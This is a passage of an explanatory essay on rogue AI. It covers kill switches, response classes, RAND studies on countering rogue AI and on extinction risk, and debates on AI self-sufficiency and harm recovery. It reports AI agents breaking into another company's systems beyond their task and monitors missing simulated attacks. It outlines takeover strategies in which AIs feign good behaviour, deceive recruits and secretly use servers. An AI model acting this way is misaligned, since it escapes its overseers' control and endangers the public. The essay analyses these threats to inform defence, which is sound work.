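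Part of the forecast looks more accurate. Open-weight models did become good at hacking in 2026, and the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI. The scenario counts an AI as rogue once nobody can control it, even if it sends its profits to the person who released it. Some criminals' agents might fit that description, but ordinary criminal use of AI does not, because the criminal can still stop the agent. The necessary abilities seem to have advanced roughly on schedule, but the predicted population of rogue AIs did not appear. This suggests that money, reliability or a lack of people and AIs trying to bring it about was a tighter limit than ability.

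### Switching off servers and closing accounts

The simplest way to stop an AI is to stop the program or switch off the servers it runs on. Switching off servers that only the AI uses harms nobody else, but switching off shared servers also interrupts other customers' work. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains, the strongest systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point. If the system runs inside one company, shutting it down mainly takes preparation, because the company controls all of those computers.

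OpenAI still relies on its staff to check serious alerts within 30 minutes, but according to Axios, the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would save time, though a false alarm could stop useful work before anyone had checked the alert.

Anthropic has concentrated more on noticing that something is wrong. A reliable off switch is of limited use if nobody knows when to press it, as OpenAI discovered in July. Anthropic uses AI to monitor AI, flag suspicious behaviour and delay risky actions. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, it ran this monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks that it had designed to be difficult. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. METR later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more weaknesses, some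 of which Anthropic has fixed.

Another method is to close an agent's accounts. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. A customer can use it to stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything in the customer's account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product can block only credentials that the customer manages. If an agent ran on somebody else's server and used its own accounts, the companies that provide those accounts would have to close them. Closing accounts too freely would also lock out innocent customers.

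Some researchers want to build the control into the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid licence. An AI running on them would lose its computing power when the licence ran out, wherever the chips were. Versions of this technology already exist, but they would need much better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use it. The licences also wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use. If the protection improved and those countries agreed, licensed chips would be a fairly strong barrier, because running a large model without advanced chips is slow and expensive.

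### Matching the response to the incident

If an AI had spread beyond one organisation, stopping it would interfere with services that other people use. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 affects a single data centre at most. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure such as networks and groups of data centres. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown, which can include the electricity supply.

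Each class takes a different form depending on whether the AI is deliberately resisting people or people have lost control by accident, for example because many AI systems react to one another too fast for anyone to supervise.

| Class | AI that works against its controllers | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve an action |
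| 1 | Shutting down parts of networks, denying access to compute | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher thinks the right response to accidents is "circuit breakers", which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Governments and companies could install many circuit breakers now without much political difficulty.

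Shutting down an AI that resists takes a series of deliberate steps, each of which must stay in force until people have confirmed that it worked. If they restore the network while a copy of the AI survives, they may have to start again, so removing the AI is a separate task from containing it. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would almost certainly remove the AI, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

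A capable AI that has only just escaped still depends on a few computers that people can identify, so a Class 0 response might be enough. If it later spreads to equipment that the authorities don't control, Class 1 measures could miss it. The authorities would then have to either tolerate the AI or do much more damage to stop it. A Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose its power to decide its own future.

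### The most extreme options

Vermeer (2025) studied three last-resort options for countering a rogue AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, an American research institute. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, threatens people on a huge scale, and can survive without human maintenance. No test has shown an AI with anything like these abilities. Vermeer chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice.

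**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Exposing all of the mainland United States to a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the pulses might not shut down an AI, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens a pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection.

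The pulse would be more likely to wreck the power grid, which people need at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that cutting power to specific data centres would be better when people know which ones to target.

Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. It would also disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment, and people would have to organise their response without the internet. The internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three approaches: getting the largest network operators to stop directing traffic, shutting down the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

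The internet's directory of names, the domain name system, may be the easiest target for a shutdown. Twelve organisations run its 13 main servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep temporary copies, so most lookups would still work for about a day after a shutdown. A capable AI might also manage without the directory, which exists mainly for people's convenience.

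The physical network is too large to disconnect completely, with more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The remaining traffic would take other routes, including satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove it.

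Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could be used against a rogue AI, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up their processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI. Digital vermin would also slow down or disable the computers for everyone else who relied on them. Either program might get out of control, and a hunter/killer would probably need nearly as much freedom as the AI it was looking for.

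Vermeer expects none of the three to be reliable and concludes that preventing such a situation matters most. This seems right for the paper's deliberately extreme scenario. But a rogue AI that still needed rented chips and a monthly income would be vulnerable to far more ordinary measures, such as a cloud company closing its account.

### Rehearsing a global attack

RAND has also tested how officials might decide which measures to use. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour exercise that was run four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former American officials, and most of the others were researchers. They played members of the committee that advises the president on national security.

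The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents had not communicated with anyone, and their goals were unknown.

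The participants first struggled to decide whom to blame. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had. They could hardly do both, so an early mistake could have ruined the later response. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting important infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

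Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and private companies, some of them foreign, had built and ran many of them. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into such machines, although people in two runs worried about security and civil rights.

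Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they did in the scenario. This is weak evidence about a real attack, because the designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in the first days. Participants asked for a detailed plan, faster analysis of unfamiliar AI models, backups for essential services, and a private channel to the Chinese government that both sides had set up beforehand. In one run, participants pointed out that they might not be able to trust their own phones and email.

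They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted to ask civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

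## Whether network access could lead to mass death

The imaginary attack in RAND's exercise killed 26 people. Some AI researchers fear that an AI could kill millions, or everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates are hard to compare because some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, estimates 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

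The arguments behind the estimates depend heavily on whether the question is about killing millions of people or killing everyone. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and destroy the AI that started it. Extinction is much harder to cause, because something would have to reach and kill the last survivors after the societies that ran the power stations had collapsed.

### RAND's extinction study

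*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try. It does not count the collapse of society as extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis.

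They studied three dangers that people already regard as possible causes of extinction.

| Scenario | RAND's finding on extinction | Step that an AI can't complete over a network | Who controls that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause it | Deciding to launch and carrying out the order | Leaders and military officers in nine countries |
| Engineered pandemic | Possible, likelihood unknown | Making a pathogen, then reaching isolated survivors | Laboratory staff and DNA suppliers, then the survivors themselves |
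| Deliberate heating of the planet | A real threat, but AI's role is unclear | Making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas | Chemical companies, their workers and regulators |

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- a connection to important physical systems
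- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, without anyone discovering the plan.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these was missing. The objective is the easiest to supply, because a person can type it in. In 2023 somebody told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, but it only searched the web for weapons and posted threats on Twitter. AIs have since shown small parts of the second and fourth abilities, by moving a robotic arm in Booz Allen's test and inventing identities in AISI's, but none has come close to the third.

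The team found that extinction would be very hard to cause but could not rule it out. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, also says extinction may seem unlikely but is possible. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He prefers measures that would be useful anyway, such as reducing nuclear weapons, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases.

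Three scenarios can't cover everything a very capable AI might think of. RAND also acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard these three routes are than of the total risk.

### Nuclear weapons

The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. The RAND team concluded that some people would survive even if an AI launched them all. The explosions couldn't reach everyone and would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

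This is reassuring about extinction, but not about mass death. In 2022, climate scientists led by Lili Xia estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine.

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. Governments can prevent the first by leaving launch decisions to humans. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to do so in November 2024, but their statement was not binding and covered only two of the nine nuclear-armed countries.

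Deception is the most plausible of the three for a network-only AI, because it leaves the physical steps to people who already have the authority to take them. RAND distinguishes false messages about an enemy from false technical data. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more. An officer might find it harder to dismiss a false warning during a war, especially if other information seemed to confirm it.

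AI that remains under human control could also worsen a nuclear crisis. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely.

### Engineered pandemics

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team judged that deliberate engineering could probably raise the death rate closer to 100%. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

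An AI can send information over a network, but somebody in a laboratory has to make a pathogen. Laboratory workers can refuse or report a suspicious request, and many companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer. RAND concluded that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this barrier is much lower. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory.

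Past attacks suggest that willing helpers are not enough to cause mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, attempted several biological attacks in the 1990s without causing any known deaths, though it killed more than 20 people with nerve gas. With better advice, its biological attacks might have killed people too. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the safeguards on some models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. But that concern is about people who already want to do harm. An AI acting alone would have to find such a person or deceive a skilled worker, who is more likely than a courier to understand what the job is for.

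Isolated communities make extinction less likely but do little to prevent millions of deaths elsewhere. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, although most people who caught the disease survived. Checks at laboratories and DNA suppliers therefore matter even for pandemics far too mild to cause extinction.

### Deliberate heating of the planet

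Vermeer's team did not think that speeding up ordinary climate change would cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world makes of plastic each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

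An AI could place orders and manage accounts, but thousands of people would have to build and run the factories, probably for years. Scientists would also notice the gas. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Making and releasing 300 million tonnes over 30 years would add 10 million tonnes a year, about 770 times that increase.

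Although the physical threat is real, this route seems the least plausible of the three for an AI working in secret, because an AI that already controlled industry would not need to hide.

### Long failures of power and services

A network-only AI could try to disrupt essential services more directly than it could start a pandemic. In 2017, Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without power for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm caused 2,975 deaths by the following February, in a population of about 3.3 million. The same death rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. Some of the deaths were caused by the storm itself, so a blackout alone might kill fewer people. But if the whole country lost power, no unaffected region could send help.

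The blackouts that cyberattacks have caused so far lasted hours. Killing millions through blackouts would probably require physical damage in several countries that would take engineers months to repair.

### Taking control before causing extinction

Critics of the RAND study argue that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly. Conquerors usually stop fighting once people obey them. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered within a day of the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about a thousand. An AI that gained similar control could take centuries to cause extinction, and could make people do the physical work. It might even cause extinction without intending to, by using land or energy for its own purposes without regard for what people needed.

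This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on survivors hiding or on scientists noticing unusual gases. If nobody can overrule the AI, noticing what it is doing may not help. But the AI would have to gain control and keep it for generations. Germany already had an army inside the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam, while a network-only AI would start without one. People might also respond to its threats by shutting down the computers it ran on.

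People could also gradually hand control to an AI without being threatened. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes how Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon modelled the ways AI could erode human agency, people's capacity to set and pursue their own goals. Boudreaux worries that there may be no clear moment when people lose this capacity. By the time they objected to one of the AI's decisions, they might depend on it too much to overrule it.

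### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more intelligent than people could take control if there were enough of them. The argument starts from the fact that training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. As an example with round numbers, suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second:

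10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

The computing that trained the model could run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates that a human-level AI developed around 2036 could run as several hundred million copies. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more.

At first these copies would run on a company's servers, and the company could switch them off. Karnofsky thinks they would look for property where they could run without being shut down. They might recruit people through deception, threats or genuine promises, and have them rent buildings and servers in their own names. Or they might appear to work for the company while secretly using its servers for something else. From either kind of base, they could earn money, recruit more people and have robots or weapons built. Most would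 behave well until they had a good chance of winning.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though none of the attackers were physically on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about superintelligent AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's central claim is that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. To show that such an AI would not need a body, they point to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. They also mention that hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of an AI, and suggest that AI companies might voluntarily put AIs in charge of fleets of robots.

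The comparison with crime bosses is imperfect because a boss in prison usually gives orders to an organisation that existed before the arrest, whose members know the boss and fear punishment. An AI would have to build its organisation from strangers, any of whom might take the money and call the police.

Karnofsky's argument depends most on whether the copies would cooperate against people. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without anyone telling them to work together, so copies can coordinate easily. But they were all working on the same test, and some agents refused to take part. Those that joined also showed little of the patience that Karnofsky describes, since they broke into another company's systems even though this did nothing for their scores. Their impatience is only weakly reassuring, because AIs that were waiting patiently would not have caused an incident.

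### Limits on a superintelligence

Greater intelligence does not help with every problem. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* suggests building defences around things that the laws of physics and the mathematics of computation and information make impossible even for a superintelligence.

In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a message from Alice to Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add more protection, and eventually they use a *one-time pad*, a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Suppose the message is a single yes or no. Alice and Bob secretly toss a coin beforehand and agree that Alice will send the true answer if it lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. If AIvan intercepts a "yes", the true answer could equally well be yes or no, and AIvan can't work out which, however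 intelligent it is, unless it learns how the coin landed.

AIvan could try to get the secret from Alice or Bob instead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is never certain, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had a 30% chance of persuading each of five people, and needed all five, it would succeed about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). Each attempt would also give someone a chance to report it. But this calculation assumes the five people decide independently. If they all relied on the same false information, one deception could persuade them all, and the AI's chance might stay close to 30%.

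Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their argument as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They hope safeguards would delay an attack and make it visible, but they don't promise that any would be perfect. The argument is strongest for a small number of very dangerous systems, such as nuclear weapons, which governments already guard closely. It is much weaker for the millions of ordinary computers a society depends on, because protecting them all would take years and human attackers already get past many defences.

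### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a more capable AI would necessarily be more powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they use *capability* for what a system can do and *power* for its ability to change the world around it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, explains that people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that capability leads to power, and so focus on controlling powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want institutions and regulations to stop capable systems from gaining that power.

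For example, a company could use a highly capable model to design chemicals without letting it order any. This applies the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend audits, monitoring and fail-safes, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the model having good intentions.

Some argue that human power comes from tools more than from raw intelligence. This is plausible, since people today are probably no more intelligent than people were 10,000 years ago but can do far more. But AI would not necessarily remain weak, because many human tools now run on computers, and an AI that gained access to them would gain some of the same power.

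The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, so their capability did give them some power, but only over computer systems. Companies also have a commercial reason to give agents wider permissions, because an agent that can place an order is more useful than one that can only recommend it. Axios notes that investors are pressing AI companies to build quickly, which makes it harder for the companies to limit what their systems may do.

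### Dependence on human industry

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power stations and replace their broken parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on by working with others.

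A very intelligent AI might learn all of this, but it would need to practise to be sure it had succeeded, and people would probably notice an AI running its own chip factory. It could instead force the engineers to keep working, but it would then have to control many people in many countries.

Some critics think this overstates what the AI would need. They argue that it would not have to keep the whole economy going, and that a few copies of it with solar panels and capable robots might run on salvaged chips while they rebuilt. They would not need a power grid or a chip factory at first, but the robots would still have to repair themselves and everything else without human help.

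In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become *self-sufficient*, meaning that it could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

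Lee points out that machines often spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, Starship's small delivery robots seemed ready to appear everywhere, but they are still uncommon. Humanoid robots also have poor hands and need frequent repairs. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is software, which AI could improve quickly.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about the number of robots. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need millions, while Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. At that rate, there could be enough robots in time for Cotra's forecast if ten million adequate ones are enough, but the forecast looks too early if AI needs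 hundreds of millions.

This dependence gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to keep people alive for now. It would not deter an AI without such goals, or one whose human operator did not care about surviving. It also offers little protection against a disaster that killed ten million people but left most power stations and chip factories running.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

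The two sides agree on much about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems could not cause a loss of control. It came out before that year's break-ins, but none of them met the report's definition of loss of control.

Researchers could settle some of the factual disagreements within a few years. Lee would change his mind if humanoid robots became cheap, reliable and numerous sooner than expected. Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production, including power stations and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and count the people still needed. She would expect a slower timeline if automation did not spread to more of these steps. Tests with volunteers could measure how often several people fall for the same deception, which would show how much protection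 joint approval gives.

Other disagreements rest on assumptions about AI that does not exist. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might invent tiny machines that copy themselves, and so not need millions of robots. Lee doubts this would happen quickly and thinks it might take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would find ways around obstacles that people consider solid, while Vermeer and Heitzenrater think some of those obstacles would hold. Tests on today's models can't settle either question. They can show that an AI has got past a particular barrier, but if it fails, a much more capable successor might still succeed.

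Cotra points out that if AI still needed people, but only a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough to sustain it after a takeover. Lee thinks AI will need far more people than that for a long time, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile, for example, when a machine breaks down.

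## Which harms can be undone

After any disaster short of extinction, people would start repairing the damage. A harm is *reversible* if they can restore the earlier state with limited effort and expense. Few harms are fully reversible, because even a short outage has some lasting effects.

| Harm | Can people undo it? | What they don't get back |
|---|---|---|
| A service that stops | Yes, once the systems run again | Whatever people needed from it in the meantime |
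| Deleted files | Yes, from a good backup | Work done since the last backup |
| Lost production | Partly, by working overtime | Sales that went to someone else |
| Broken equipment | Yes, at the cost of repairing or replacing it | The money and the months of waiting |
| Altered records | Only if someone can find the alterations | Decisions based on the false records |
| Exposed secrets | No, although passwords are replaceable | The secrecy |
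| Deaths | No | The people who died |

One attack often does several kinds of harm. In May 2021, ransomware forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computers. The criminals provided the decryption key for free within a week, but the service didn't have all its servers working again until September. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites five Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy the attack interrupted. Tumour cells can multiply during such a gap, so restoring the computers did not undo all of the harm.

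### A simple estimate of the loss

Suppose *N* systems fail at once, each costs its owner *c* dollars a day while it is down, and engineers restore them at an even pace over *T* days. The average system is then down for half of that time:

total loss = N × c × T ÷ 2 + permanent losses

If 10,000 systems each lose $1,000 a day while they are down, and they are restored at a steady rate, a 2-day recovery costs $10 million and a 30-day recovery costs $150 million, not counting permanent losses.

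The tenth day of an outage often does more harm than the first, but the formula counts them equally. A company may live off its stock and savings for a week and then go bankrupt, and a hospital can safely postpone a cancer operation for a few days but not for two months. The formula also leaves out losses to the victims' customers, which can exceed the victims' own, as they did after NotPetya.

Recovery also takes longer when more systems fail, if the same engineers have to repair them all. If they can restore *r* systems a day, *T* equals N ÷ r, and the loss before permanent harm becomes:

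c × N² ÷ (2 × r)

When repair capacity is fixed, twice as many failures can cost four times as much, because twice as many systems are down and repairs take twice as long. If engineers can restore 5,000 systems a day, 10,000 failures take two days to repair and cost $10 million, while 20,000 take four days and cost $40 million. Attacks on many organisations in the same week could therefore do much more damage than the same attacks spread over a year.

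### Backups and rebuilding

Computers recover fastest when a clean copy of their data survives, so attackers try to destroy the copies. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had targeted their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Of the organisations whose backups survived, 46% recovered within a week, compared with 26% of the others. Organisations that lost their backups may have had weaker security in general, so the backups probably don't explain the whole difference.

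Restoring data from a backup also requires working servers and software that runs on them. After criminals attacked the British Library in October 2023, it still had safe copies of its digital collections. But the attack had destroyed many of its servers, and some of its old software would not run on new ones. The library took 11 weeks to put a searchable version of its main catalogue back online, and some services took more than a year.

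Staff also have to restore systems in the right order. After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had backups of many servers but could do little with them until it recovered the directory used to verify users and machines. The only surviving copy was in its Ghana office, which a power cut had disconnected from the network before NotPetya could reach it.

### Why tampering is harder to reverse than deletion

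Backups help much less against tampering, because someone has to separate the false entries from the real ones, which can take a very long time. Suppose a company has a million customer records. Over three months, staff update 200,000 of them and an intruder secretly changes another 1,000. Comparing the records with an old backup would turn up 201,000 differences. Checking each for one minute would take 3,350 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. If the intruder had deleted the 1,000 records instead, the same comparison would have found them almost at once.

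A log of every change, stored where the intruder can't reach it, would shorten the search. It would help less if the intruder had made the changes through a real employee's account.

Tampering with software is hard to undo because the intruder may leave a hidden way back in, and the owner can't rely on a compromised machine to report it. In December 2020, investigators discovered that spies had tampered with updates to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks. The American government told federal agencies to assume that the spies had compromised every machine the program monitored, and to rebuild those machines from trusted sources. In 2023 the security company Barracuda went further and told customers to replace its hacked email filters with new hardware, even if they had already patched the filters. Rebuilding or replacing a machine is slow and expensive, but the owner doesn't have to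 find everything the intruder changed.

### Restarting a power grid

Most power stations can't start without electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and control systems. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few stations that can start by themselves, such as hydroelectric dams and gas turbines with their own diesel generators. This is called a *black start*. The operators then use those stations to power a line to the next station, and reconnect customers in small groups. Supply has to match demand throughout, so reconnecting too many customers at once can bring the grid down again.

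Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 and had restored it to nearly everyone by the next morning. Hydroelectric stations helped with the recovery, and Spain also received power from France and Morocco. The blackout was not caused by a cyberattack, and most of the equipment still worked. Britain has set a more cautious target for its grid operator. By the end of 2026, it should be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within a day and all demand within five days.

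A cyberattack could slow a black start. Operators might not trust their screens, and crews would have to coordinate by phone while the batteries at mobile phone masts ran down. There is no well-documented case of a country restarting its whole grid during an attack, so nobody knows how much longer it would take.

### Replacing large transformers

A black start can't restore broken equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, are the hardest part of the grid to replace. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that over four years the wait for a transformer in the United States has grown from about six months to more than two years. Manufacturers usually build each one to order, and only one American mill makes the special steel that large ones need.

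Other estimates vary with the type of transformer. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, which found that waits in mid-2025 averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. The head of Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, told S&P Global (2026) that waits were still as long as 40 months. An industry survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA) found waits of up to four years for large transformers.

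One broker told Power Magazine that there is no real shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months. He makes money from such sales, and the 12 to 14 months start only after the customer has approved the engineering drawings. Even if his estimate is right, a city could not wait a year for power.

These are ordinary waiting times, and an emergency could shorten them. In 2012, American engineers moved a transformer designed for emergencies from St Louis to Houston and had it working within a week. Some damage can also be repaired. Gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation in 2013, but the power company rerouted electricity and finished its repairs in 27 days.

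The grid can cope with losing a few transformers because there are spares. Losing hundreds would be far worse, because the spares would run out and most utilities hit later would have to wait for factories to build replacements. Nobody has shown that an AI could destroy that many transformers over a network.

Spares may also become scarcer. Tuddenham describes a Johns Hopkins University study that projects that, if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years. A trade disruption could raise the shortfall to about 25%. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortage of grid equipment. The researchers recommend more standard designs so that one transformer can replace another, which would also help after an attack.

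### Deaths linked to attacks on hospitals

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

Hospitals under attack often turn ambulances away, so the patients they admit during an attack may be healthier or sicker than usual. The researchers therefore followed people who were already in hospital when the attack began. Patients in hospital on any given day are sicker on average than those who have recently gone home, so the researchers measured the difference in death rates between these two groups at the attacked hospitals, then subtracted the corresponding difference at similar hospitals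 elsewhere in the state.

About 3.7% of patients in this comparison died in hospital. According to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, an attack raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points (34%), or about one extra death for every 80 patients. A second comparison, with hospitals that criminals attacked later, gave an increase of 1.40 points (38%). The true increase could be much smaller or larger, since the margin of error on the first estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or 11% to 57%.

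Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the first estimate to 1.15 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated an increase of only 0.77 points and found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the extra hospital deaths may therefore have been of patients who would soon have died anyway. The evidence that attacks kill patients is fairly strong, but the number of deaths is uncertain.

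Straw and colleagues cite the same research's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The estimate leaves out younger patients with other insurance and anyone who died because an ambulance had to travel further.

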